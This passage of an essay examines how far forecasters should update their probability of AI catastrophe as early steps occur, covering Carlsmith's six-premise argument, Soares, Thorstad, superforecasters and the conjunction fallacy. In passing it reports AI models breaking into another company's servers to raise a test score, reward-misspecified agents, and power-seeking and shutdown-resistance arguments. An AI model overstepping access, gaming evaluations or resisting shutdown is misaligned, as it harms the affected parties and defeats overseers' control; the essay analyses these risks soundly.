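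Kaufman also defended the method in general, pointing out that businesses often estimate how many people will become customers by estimating the share who pass each step on the way to a purchase. He thought this works fairly well, and much better than guessing the final share directly. But the comparison makes the cryonics estimate look somewhat more reliable than it is. A business can measure its conditional probabilities by counting how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next. Nobody has counts like that for cryonics or AI takeover, so those conditional probabilities have to be imagined. Still, Kaufman was right that two examples, one of them his own disputed model, are weak evidence for calling a method a fallacy, and he asked for more cases.

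The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that multiplying conditional probabilities can't be a fallacy in itself, because the chain rule is true. The errors come from treating optional steps as required, and from giving later steps probabilities that ignore what one would have learned by then.

### Steps that share a cause

A jar of jelly beans shows how badly people can misjudge those later probabilities. Suppose the beans are all red, all green or all blue, and each colour is equally likely. The chance of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is one third, because if the first bean is blue, every later bean has a 100% chance of being blue. Someone who used one third for every draw would multiply it by itself 100 times and get about 2 in 10^48.

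The first blue bean raises the probability of the whole sequence from 33% to 100%, and the other 99 beans don't change it. Someone who mistakenly treated the draws as independent would also triple their probability after the first bean, but the result would still be extremely small because their starting probability was far too low.

Real steps are seldom so closely tied. In his replies to criticism of his report, Carlsmith suggests that when one underlying factor drives several steps, a good argument should make that factor a premise of its own. For the nomination, the factor might be that Trump was a really effective campaigner. Suppose there was a 10% chance of this in August 2015. If it was true, he had a 95% chance of passing each stage, and if it was false, 40%. These numbers are invented, but they show what a shared cause does:

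| Stages passed | Chance of passing the next one | Chance of nomination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 8% |
| 1 | 51% | 17% |
| 2 | 61% | 33% |
| 3 | 73% | 54% |
| 4 | 83% | 74% |
| 5 | 89% | 89% |

The first two stages are near Silver's 50%. After that the odds improve, because each success makes it more likely that Trump is the strong kind of candidate. After the fourth stage, the chance of nomination is 74%, matching the markets when Yudkowsky wrote. A person could therefore have thought Trump's nomination unlikely in August, had no special insight into the early stages, and still have been right to take him very seriously by March.

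That update is large, but it breaks no rule. In the model with a shared cause, passing four stages raises the probability from 7.7% to 74%, a little under 10 times. In Silver's scheme, which ignores the shared cause, it raises the probability from 1.6% to 25%, or 16 times. Silver's scheme therefore gives the larger proportional increase, but its final probability is far too low because its starting probability was also far too low, at about a fifth of the other model's.

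The shared cause raises the probability by 66 percentage points rather than 23, and this may be what people have in mind when they say that correlated steps call for a big update. But most of those points come from the higher starting probability, which anyone who had thought about why Trump might succeed could have worked out in August.

### Soares against Carlsmith's six premises

Nate Soares of MIRI made the same kind of criticism of Carlsmith's 5% estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2070. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) wrote that when people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, their answer tends towards 1 in 2^n, whatever the subject. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the format of the argument.

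Carlsmith had already warned in his report that people may fail to imagine updating on the earlier premises, and that a reluctance to give high probabilities will make the overall probability fall as premises are added. He also warned of the opposite danger, that an argument with very few premises hides how many things it depends on. By Soares's rule, going from six premises to three should multiply the overall probability by eight, but Carlsmith's stayed at about 5%. This is only weak evidence against Soares's suspicion, because Carlsmith had tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the two versions and admitted that he had got used to thinking in terms of six premises.

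Soares assigned his own probabilities to both versions. He gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He quickly chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% for the six, which multiply to 69%. He took the difference as a sign that he too was failing to condition properly, and thought the true risk was higher than either figure.

Soares argues that the future usually goes in a direction nobody named. So if it does follow the first one or two steps on somebody's list, the process that produced the list "was probably onto something", and the remaining steps should get much higher probabilities. He also expects some common force to drive all the steps.

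Carlsmith accepted the first part of this but had more trouble finding the common force. How hard it is to make AI safe has little to do with how soon powerful AI arrives or how competently governments respond. He thought that if those premises are linked, it is mostly through the people making the argument, since evidence that Yudkowsky was right about one would be evidence that he is right about the others.

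A correct prediction is stronger evidence when the predicted event was less likely. Carlsmith imagines someone warning that on New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. This scenario deserves a tiny probability, and multiplying the probabilities of its steps is a valid way to reach that conclusion. But if you then win the lottery just before New Year, you should start to suspect that this person has foresight, because a lottery win is very unlikely to be predicted correctly by chance. A correct prediction that companies would spend heavily on more capable AI is much weaker evidence, because many people with no theory of catastrophe expected the same.

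Some of Carlsmith's premises are probably linked more directly. Soares doubts that there is much room between an AI that can do a trillion dollars of damage and one that can kill everybody, so if premise 4 came true, premise 5 usually would too. Carlsmith had some sympathy for this view and had been thinking about revising premise 5. If he had raised it from 40% to 80%, his total would have doubled from about 5% to about 10% before anything had happened. Seeing premise 4 come true would still have multiplied that total by 1.54. But once the first four premises were known to be true, the probability of catastrophe would have been 76% instead of 38%.

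### Does a careful conditional estimate escape the problem?

A more recent exchange shows how little agreement there is on this. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog divided their scenario into five steps. He gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to make them safe, 30% that more sophisticated methods also fail, 40% that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and 80% that the AI can then defeat humanity. The product is 2.6%. He denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy because each number assumed that the earlier safeguards had failed. He thought Trump's stages were different because a candidate who got through the first three would very likely get through the rest.

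Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that calling a probability conditional doesn't make it conditional. The blogger had also appealed to the "outside view" on each step, meaning a judgement from general uncertainty without a detailed picture of the situation. Harms thinks this can't work deep inside a chain of assumptions. Suppose someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in 2026, 99% in 2027 and so on for a century, because 99% sounds cautious. Together, these estimates imply a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

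Harms was criticizing a low estimate, but the criticism applies equally to high ones. The multiple-stage fallacy makes whichever outcome the author has divided into steps look too unlikely. Here that outcome is survival, which needs a hundred steps, so reluctance to give any step a probability above 99% inflates the risk.

Soares had made a similar point by listing things humanity might need in order to survive until 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture that takes the danger seriously. Someone trying to be modest might give these 50%, 75% and 60% (not Soares's own numbers), which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. That figure and Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe should add up to nearly 100%, but they add up to only 27.5%, because one estimate divides survival into conditions that must all hold and the other divides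 catastrophe.

Carlsmith answers that humanity surely doesn't need all three. It might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. A commenter on Harms's essay explains that if a catastrophe requires every step, the failure of any one step is enough for survival. That is correct, and it means Soares's list doesn't describe the situation as well as Carlsmith's steps do. But it doesn't show that all of Carlsmith's steps are required, or that his probability for each is right.

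### Alternative routes to the same end

A list of steps also understates a risk if the catastrophe can happen without some of them. Yudkowsky includes this among the common mistakes, though he didn't think it mattered much for the Trump forecast. Arbital adds that Trump had won enough delegates by the end of the fifth stage, so the convention fight, Silver's sixth stage, never took place.

Kaufman rejected this criticism of his cryonics model. People had suggested other ways a frozen person might live again, but he found them all far less likely than the main one. He gave physical revival, as opposed to scanning the brain and running it on a computer, less than a 0.1% chance. Carlsmith similarly doubted that routes outside his six premises accounted for as much as half the risk from power-seeking AI. In cases like these, adding the neglected routes would less than double the total probability.

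The other routes matter more for Bentham's Bulldog. Harms lists several that the five steps leave out, such as a single hostile system holding humanity hostage while most others behave well, or people gradually giving up control in order to compete. People might also use an obedient AI to do something terrible. Bentham's Bulldog had put that last danger at 8%, three times his figure for the route he divided into steps.

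Arguments from alternative routes can exaggerate too. Soares notes that with n separate routes to disaster and a modest 50% for each, the total tends towards (2^n − 1)/2^n, or 63 in 64 for six routes. Even at 5% each, ten independent routes give a 40% chance of disaster. But if all ten require the same condition, and that condition has only an 8% chance, the total can't be more than 8%. A person who says "there are many ways this could go wrong" may never write the calculation down, which makes the exaggeration harder to spot than in a list of steps with a number beside each.

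Separate routes to catastrophe raise its initial probability, but they reduce the factor by which observing a step on one route raises the total. Suppose Bentham's Bulldog learned that ordinary training fails to make AI safe. That would multiply the risk on his five-step route by 3.3, from 2.6% to 8.6%. If his 8% for misuse is separate and stays the same, his total would rise from 10.6% to 16.6%, a factor of only 1.6.

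### What a sceptic should do when a step happens

The warning about the multiple-stage fallacy therefore mainly concerns the starting probability. Someone who follows Yudkowsky's and Soares's advice will give later steps higher probabilities, look for shared causes and add the missing routes. They can and should do all of this before observing any step. The 1/P(E) limit then applies to the new starting probability just as it did to the old one.

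Following the advice can even make the later jump smaller, because a person who already thinks a step is likely learns less from seeing it. If the first three AI premises were confirmed, Carlsmith's original 5.1% would rise to 24.7%, nearly five times as high, and Soares's 69% would rise to 90%, 1.3 times as high. Both estimates would increase by about 20 percentage points, so the gap between them would stay about the same.

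A sceptic has one good reason to move further than the old calculation allows. If people learn more from real surprises than from imagined ones, the day a step happens is a good time to re-estimate the remaining steps. In March 2016 Silver's scheme gave 25%, but anyone who could see how Trump was winning had no reason to stick to that number, and might have ended up well above the limit for their original one. As in the levee town, though, the excess only corrects an old mistake, so a sceptic whose original probabilities were sound has no reason to go beyond the limit.

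People can also resist this correction. Wang noticed that in 2015 the polls favored Trump while traditional signs, such as fundraising and support from party leaders, favored other candidates. In *Thoughts on Faulty Priors*, he argued that analysts committed to the traditional signs found it hard to accept concrete evidence of public opinion and fell behind ordinary journalists.

Silver's own history shows the danger of overcorrecting after a mistake. During the 2012 campaign, he criticised experts for being too sure that Herman Cain, another outsider, would lose the Republican nomination. Cain dropped out a month later. Silver told readers in 2016 that he had "over-learned" from this, and so was too confident that Trump would lose. According to Business Insider, he saw a risk that commentators would also overcorrect and overrate the next candidate who resembled Trump.

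## The case for a small update

Supporters of a small update say that most of the doubt was about steps that haven't happened yet. If a scenario is improbable almost entirely because of two of its six steps, news about the other four hardly changes its overall probability. Confirming Carlsmith's first two premises, which most AI news is about, would raise his overall probability to only 9.9%. The other 90% reflects doubt about whether safe AI is hard to build, whether dangerous systems will do great damage, and whether people will fail to stop them.

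The steps of a scenario that people observe tend to be the likely ones, because likely events happen more often. Scenarios usually begin with existing trends and only later reach events without precedent. The first few confirmed steps should therefore often raise the probability of the catastrophe only a little, however alarming they look at the time.

The remaining argument for a small update is psychological. When the early events in a scenario happen, the later ones become easier to picture, and people tend to mistake that ease for a higher probability.

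### Why a detailed story seems more likely

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports an experiment with 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that, in 1983, Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. Everyone chose from nine probability categories, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

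The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the break with an invasion. Every future with both events contains a break, so the second number should not have been higher than the first, but it was more than three times as high. Judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

The same thing happened with other stories. The forecasters put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Among 245 Canadian students, those asked about a flood that would drown over 1,000 people somewhere in North America gave it a 2.2% chance on average, while those asked about such a flood caused by a Californian earthquake gave it 3.1%.

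A causal link between the events seems to produce much of the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students which was more probable: that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. 58% chose the second answer, which can't be right. When they asked another 90 students a version in which the man over 55 was somebody else, 29% made the error. People also make the mistake much less often when they estimate how many men in a group fit each description instead of estimating a probability.

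Their explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together, and the easier judgment inflates the harder one. Suppose an invasion has a 1% chance, and a break in relations would follow it 20% of the time, so the chance of both is 0.2%. Someone with the 20% in mind might say 2%. If the invasion happens, the right answer becomes 20%, which is 100 times the correct starting estimate but only ten times this person's. People who found the whole story convincing from the start should therefore raise their estimate by a smaller factor, because it already included part of the increase.

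The experiments are limited evidence for a small update. Nobody told the forecasters that Russia had invaded Poland and then asked again, so the results measure belief in whole stories before any part has come true. The two estimates also came from different people, and perhaps reading about Poland showed one group a route to a break that the other had overlooked. In that case 0.14% was too low and 0.47% may have been about right. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment can't show which is wrong.

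Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something is feasible. They objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities, partly because scenarios make outcomes reached by a series of likely steps seem more probable than equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. Avoiding an AI catastrophe is partly the second kind of outcome. A company might delay a release, an engineer might find the flaw early, or a government might ban the most dangerous uses. None of these is very likely or makes much of a story on its own, but the chance that at least one of them happens may be quite high.

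### Describing one outcome in more detail than the other

Tversky and another psychologist, Derek Koehler, developed a general account of such judgements in *Support Theory* (1994). According to this theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. When people compare A with B:

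judged probability of A = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

Breaking a description into specific possibilities usually increases its total support. Suppose "the town floods" has a support of 1 and "the town stays dry" has 9, so the judged probability of a flood is 10%. Now suppose the weather and the levee stay the same, but someone spells out the ways a flood could happen. The flood's support might double, which would raise its judged probability to 18%. If someone instead spells out the ways the town could stay dry, and doubles that support to 18, the judged probability of a flood falls to about 5%.

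The theory implies that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, while separate judgements of three or more possibilities tend to total more. In experiments reported in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found exceptions to the first part, with the probabilities of two opposites sometimes adding up to more than 100% and sometimes to less.

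Experts make the same mistake about their own subjects. In his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists worked through detailed scenarios, such as whether Quebec would leave Canada. Imagining each future made it seem more likely, and some experts gave probabilities that totalled well over 100%. The effect was stronger among the experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas, than among hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea, even though the foxes were usually the better forecasters.

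An incident such as the Hugging Face break-in invites this error because people discussing what could happen next describe each possible disaster separately, but sum up the harmless outcomes as "nothing much comes of it". Describing both kinds of outcome in equal detail would help. But a sceptic can exploit the same effect by listing a dozen ways things might turn out fine, so support theory doesn't by itself favour a low estimate.

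### Ten steps to transformative AI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) multiplies the probabilities of several steps to estimate a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI, and Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. The last column below shows what the 0.4% would become if only the step in that row were certain.

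| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms good enough for transformative AI | 60% | 0.7% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 1.0% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human | 16% | 2.5% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 0.7% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% | 0.9% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.6% |
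| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.6% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 0.4% |

None of the ten steps was settled by December 2026. Software has improved most visibly, and someone might now reasonably give the first two steps 90% and 80%. That would triple the overall probability to 1.2%. The running-cost and chip-production steps depend on how much computing power the finished system will need, which is hard to know before somebody builds it. Robots remain far from doing most physical work as cheaply as people.

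The last five steps, which together have a 38% chance, can't be confirmed early, because a war or a new law could still stop progress in 2042. Nothing had derailed AI development by December 2026, when nearly a fifth of the period had passed. If the danger were spread evenly over the years, that would raise the 38% to about 45%, and the total from 0.4% to just under 0.5%. The true increase is probably smaller, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the risks of regulation and war to grow as AI gets closer to replacing human workers.

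That expectation also supports a small update in general. The case for a large update relies on steps that make each other more likely, but success at one step can also make a later step less likely. In this model, AI that threatens everybody's job gives governments a reason to regulate it, and American success gives Russia a reason to lash out.

The obvious objection is that this is the multiple-stage fallacy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated it. They admit that a list of ten probabilities will almost certainly give a low product, but say that they estimated each one conditionally and kept the steps general enough to cover the alternative routes. The format still affects the result a lot. Their ten numbers have a geometric mean of 58%. A mean of 79% would have given a total of 10%, and few people can reliably tell a 58% chance from a 79% chance for events like these.

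The running-cost step is the most doubtful. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that hardware in 2023 was about 100,000 times less efficient than the brain, and expect at most a hundredfold improvement within 15 years. Better software would have to close the remaining gap of about a thousandfold. If a company started selling an AI that could learn and do nearly any office job for a few dollars an hour, that would largely settle the first three steps. The total probability would then rise from 0.4% to about 10%, and anyone who had dismissed the subject because of the 0.4% would have to reconsider.

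Their number is also not an estimate of catastrophe. They point out that an AI that designs a deadly virus needs to succeed only once, so it doesn't matter whether the AI is cheap or whether capable robots exist. Most of the ten steps are unnecessary for that kind of danger.

### Small misbehaviour and catastrophic misbehaviour

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts Carlsmith's point that power is useful for many goals but denies that this is enough to support the argument for catastrophe. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The catastrophe requires AI systems that want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

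Researchers have many examples of AI systems pursuing the wrong goal. One agent had to minimise the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Misalignment can also be minor, as in an AI that slightly overvalues green tea. Thorstad accepts that the researchers' examples are real failures, but says that none comes close to the degree of failure the argument needs.

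He also thinks that such mistakes become less likely as systems grow more capable and train on more varied data. To illustrate this, he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a system that can explain why an action is wrong may still take it when doing a task. In the Hugging Face break-in, a month after his paper, models far more capable than the ones in his key-and-chest example broke into another company's servers to get a better test score. That counts against his claim that capability will reduce the problem, but the models' apparent goal was much more limited than ruling humanity.

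Thorstad is equally doubtful about mathematical arguments for power-seeking. The AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about an agent that can either shut down or move to a place with more options. If you shuffle the agent's rewards among the possible outcomes, at least as many shuffles favour keeping the options as favour shutting down. Thorstad replies that designers could replace the single shut-down state with a large "Dreamland" of harmless states, such as counting sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents would then go there and never leave. If a clever agent would see through that trick, counting options is a poor guide to what it will do.

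Counting shuffles also doesn't tell us which goals training will produce. A man who helps an old lady across the street would rob her if the values he places on helping and robbing her were swapped, but that doesn't mean he nearly became a robber. An AI that resists being shut down is dangerous on this scale only if it is already pursuing something catastrophic, so evidence of such resistance would do little to reduce Thorstad's main doubt.

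His paper shows gaps in two leading arguments but does not show that their conclusion is improbable. To show that, he would need a positive reason to expect training to give AI systems enough concern for people.

### Where different people put their doubt

Thorstad had earlier reviewed Carlsmith's report and assigned a probability to each premise. Another reviewer, the philosopher David Wallace, did the same for the first five. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment, paid by Carlsmith's employer, collected estimates from superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts.

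| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Wallace | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful planning AI becomes possible | 65% | 80% | 10% | 75% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 4. Deployed systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 25% | 95% | 30% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% | 75% | 0.5% |
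| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | – | 98% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% | 2% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters found the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did, but their overall probability was a fifth of his. They gave those three premises a joint probability of 42%, so confirming all of them would raise their overall probability only from 1% to 2.4%, while Carlsmith's would rise to 24.7%. Nearly all the superforecasters' doubt is about whether the damage would be severe and whether people would fail to recover from it, so a small update is right for someone with their numbers.

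The superforecasters' numbers are not entirely consistent, though. Their probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, not 1%. This can happen even if nobody made a mistake, because each figure combines many people's answers. On a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance that AI as capable as humans arrives by 2070, and a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 if it does.

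Carlsmith moved only a little towards them. Their written arguments mostly didn't persuade him, and he was unsure how much a record of short-run forecasts should count when the question is about 2070. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people rate the risk lower than he does.

Wallace mostly doubted the first premise. If powerful planning AI arrived, his 2% could rise to as much as 20%, a far bigger update than anyone else in the table would make on the same news. He also doubted that people would teach AI systems their goals through anything as crude as training data. If powerful AI arrived by that method, he would have reason to raise some of his later probabilities too.

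On Thorstad's estimates, confirming the first premise would barely change the probability of catastrophe. Confirming the third would multiply it by 1,000, but only to 0.02%, because he gives the fifth premise such a low probability. By then, though, other people would have good reason to stop relying on his estimates. Suppose someone is initially 90% confident that Thorstad's estimates are right and 10% confident that Carlsmith's are. Their probability of catastrophe is about 0.5%. Confirming the first premise raises it to 0.7%, since both men thought that premise fairly likely. Confirming the second as well raises it to 2.7%, and confirming the third raises it to about 25%. The last increase is so large because Thorstad gave the third premise one chance in a thousand and Carlsmith gave it two in five, so confirming it leaves hardly any reason to prefer Thorstad's estimates for the remaining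 premises.

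## The case that the update should already have been made

Some people who were unmoved by the Hugging Face break-in are very worried about AI. They think that anyone who expects a precursor should raise their probability of catastrophe at that point, and raise it further when the precursor arrives only as far as they had been unsure it would happen. Joseph Carlsmith argued this in a 2023 essay, where he admitted that he, like many people, became much more worried whenever a company released a better AI model, even though better models were predictable. In 2024 Scott Alexander made a similar argument about disasters and scandals in general.

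### Carlsmith's "scary smart" model

Carlsmith wrote when GPT-4 was new, and asked readers to think ahead to GPT-6. Suppose someone is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart", whatever that means to them. If it is, they put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their probability today should then be:

80% × 50% + 20% × 10% = 42%

They already put the probability of catastrophe at 42% before the model existed, and they raise it only to 50% if the model does turn out to be scary smart.

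Now take someone who can't really picture such a model. They guess that catastrophe would have a 20% chance if it were scary smart and 10% otherwise, which makes 18% today. Then they meet the model, get a fright, and say 50%. But they had thought this event 80% likely, so it could have raised their 18% to at most 22.5%. Carlsmith shows that such a person would also accept a losing bet. They would agree today that if the model is scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of catastrophe, because they expect the ticket to be worth $20 by then. When the time comes, they think it is worth $50. (Collecting on the bet would be a problem.)

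Carlsmith had made this mistake himself. His report's estimates of 5% for catastrophe and 65% for powerful planning AI implied that once such systems existed, he would be about 92% sure that things would turn out fine. He realised that he didn't expect to feel that confident when facing machines that beat people at science, strategy and persuasion. If he had expected to put the chance of catastrophe at 50% at that point, his 2021 estimate should have been at least 32%.

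He blames a failure of imagination. In April 2023 he read about an experiment in which researchers put 25 AI characters into a small simulated town, where they organised a Valentine's Day party. Afterwards he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation too. Yet a friend had told him months earlier that simulations full of intelligent agents were coming, and he hadn't doubted it.

### The 1/x rule

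Carlsmith's general rule is that people should see at most a 1/x chance that the probability they assign to a claim will ever rise x-fold. For example, they should see at most a 50% chance that it will ever double and at most a 10% chance that it will ever rise tenfold.

Under the expected-evidence rule, a person's current probability should equal the average of their possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone who gives the scenario a 2% probability thinks there is a 60% chance that they will later raise it to 4% or more. Even if they dropped to zero in every other case, the average would be at least 2.4%, so 2% is too low today.

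The rule is very strict for people who assign tiny probabilities. Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% would have to rise 50,000-fold to reach 1%, so someone who shares it should think there is at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that their estimate will ever get that high. If an impressive new model is enough to raise their estimate to 1%, they must have thought such a model almost impossible. If they had thought it more likely than not, it could have raised their estimate to no more than 0.00004%.

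Carlsmith applies the same test to people who say they will take the risk seriously once a leading scientific journal does. Suppose such a person puts the risk at 0.1%, would raise that to 2% after a suitable paper in *Nature*, and thinks there is a 10% chance that one will appear in the next ten years. That possibility alone contributes 0.2%, so their estimate should already be at least 0.2%.

The rule doesn't limit falls in probability in the same way. Someone who puts catastrophe at 10% can be 90% sure of dropping to 5%, provided that the remaining 10% of cases would take them to 55%. But the rule does restrict pessimists, because it also applies to the probability of survival. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance that they will ever put survival at 1% or higher.

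Carlsmith warns against using the rule to defend an old number. He imagines someone pressing you for the probability that the next president will be a potato. You say one in 10^50, then change it to one in 10^40. The rule implies that you had at most one chance in ten billion of making that change, but the change shows only that you had never thought about the question. If an old estimate of catastrophe was equally careless, he would rather people admitted the mistake and moved to the right number at once. He suspects that his own estimate of 5% was wrong.

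### Predicting which way you will move

Being able to predict the direction of your next update is consistent with this sort of reasoning, though many people think it isn't. Someone who is 99% sure that Trump has won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, has a 99% chance of becoming slightly more confident and a 1% chance of dropping to 0%, so the expected change in their confidence is zero.

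Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, suggested a better example to Carlsmith. You are in a boat on a river, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign a mile ahead will tell you so. You also think a waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your probability of dying is 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign, in which case your probability of dying will rise to 10%. You will therefore probably become more worried about dying, even though you think you probably won't die.

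A person who thinks powerful AI is likely but would probably not cause a catastrophe is in a similar position. Under Carlsmith's original numbers, his estimate had a 65% chance of rising from 5.1% to 7.9% and a 35% chance of falling to zero. Becoming a little more worried as AI improves is therefore not evidence of bad reasoning. But someone on the river who sees no sign and raises their estimate from 8% to 50% is either reacting to more than the missing sign or was wrong to start at 8%.

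The river example depends on being unable to tell a big waterfall from a small one in advance. If you could hear a big one from a mile away, silence would reassure you. Sceptics who expect good news, such as better methods for inspecting what AI systems are doing, should expect to become less worried over time. Carlsmith also criticises pessimists who count early warning signs as evidence for their view but aren't reassured when none appear. In 2018 he overheard a pessimist say that he would accept empirical arguments for concern, but only theoretical ones for comfort.

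Someone who has already accounted for foreseeable events will still have plenty of updating to do. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that small changes should be common. A probability that starts at p has to end at 0 or 100% once the question is settled, and the squares of its changes must add up, on average, to p × (1 − p). Someone who starts at 10% and always moves one percentage point at a time will need 900 moves on average, or nearly one a week for 20 years. One commenter asked why the steps should be small. Frequent small updates are right only if the evidence arrives gradually, since one large jump at the end would satisfy the same sum.

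### Alexander on dramatic events

Alexander's main example is whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Suppose that before the pandemic a person thought two theories were equally likely, one in which the chance of a lab-leak pandemic is 33% per decade and another in which it is 10%. The average is about 21%. If COVID was a leak, the first theory becomes about three times as likely as the second, and the chance of a lab-leak pandemic in the next decade rises to about 27.5%. If it wasn't, the chance falls to about 20%. Alexander argues that the answer matters much less than people think, because anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably ban it at 20% too.

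The change is small because this person already took leaks seriously. Suppose someone else was 90% confident that the chance was only 1% per decade, and gave the 33% theory the other 10%. Their average would have been 4.2%, and a leak would raise it sixfold to 26%, almost where the first person ended up. Alexander's arithmetic shows only that people whose earlier estimates were already fairly high learn little from dramatic events.

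He applies the same reasoning to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Analysts could have estimated from the sizes of earlier terrorist attacks that an enormous one would come every 50 years, say. The government could have prepared for that and carried on as planned when the attack came. His argument is stronger for mass shootings, because there have been over a hundred and we learn very little from one more about the politics of the people who commit them.

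Alexander also thinks that people who learn too much from one event will learn the opposite from the next. After the fraud at Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, critics told effective altruists, including Alexander, that companies need strong boards and that people should be quick to call out a deceptive chief executive. Then, after OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman, they heard that boards should be careful and that nobody should accuse a chief executive without firm proof.

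Alexander allows several exceptions. An event may show that the old model was wrong, for example if an organisation nobody had counted as a threat turned out to be behind an attack. Some events are so improbable that a single instance should change our beliefs a lot. If King Charles turned out to be an alien lizard, it would be reasonable to wonder whether Joe Biden was one too. A single case can also show how a particular person behaves, as when a spouse cheats at the first opportunity.

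His most important qualification is that dramatic events matter for coordination even when they shouldn't change anyone's beliefs. Many people in Hollywood knew about sexual abuse in the industry before the accusations against the producer Harvey Weinstein. Few would start a campaign alone, because they expected to lose and feared retaliation. The accusations made everyone aware that everyone else knew, so people could expect support if they spoke up. Similarly, an AI incident could be a good moment to pass a safety law even if lawmakers' estimates of the probability of catastrophe have hardly changed.

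### Harmless crossings of a feared line

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander considers warnings that seem to have failed. A doctor tells a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg, and dies.

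Alexander sees the same mistake in debates about AI. Some people mocked supporters of SB 1047, a proposed California law on AI safety, for worrying about models trained with 10^25 computing operations, because models trained with 10^23 and 10^24 had turned out to be safe. But a warning that something might be dangerous usually expresses a low probability. He illustrates this with two theories about sending Western weapons to Ukraine. On one, each new type of weapon has a 2% chance of provoking Russia into using a nuclear weapon, and on the other the chance is zero. If both theories start at 50%, three new types without a nuclear response lower the first only to 48.5%. It would take 109 to lower it to 10%.

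People who warned with more confidence should lose credibility faster. If each weapon had a 50% chance of provoking a nuclear response under the first theory, three deliveries without such a response would have cut the theory's probability from 50% to 11%.

Harmless crossings can even raise the probability that the next one is harmful. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a drug is safe at any dose, and a 5% chance for each of ten increasing doses that the drug first becomes deadly there. After three safe doses, the probability that it is deadly at some level has fallen from 50% to 41%. But the probability that the next dose is deadly has risen from 5% to 5.9%, because ruling out the first three doses makes each remaining possibility more likely.

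Alexander accepts that this defence works only for risks that grow. A drug becomes toxic at some dose, but elections don't become more likely to end in dictatorship just because more of them have passed. If someone predicts with 90% confidence before every election that it will lead to dictatorship, we should soon stop listening. He thinks AI is like the drug, since it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems in 2500. That is a good reason to expect AI to gain dangerous abilities eventually, but it doesn't show that humanity must at some point lose control, so a sceptic about the later steps can accept it.

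### Precursors that nobody imagined

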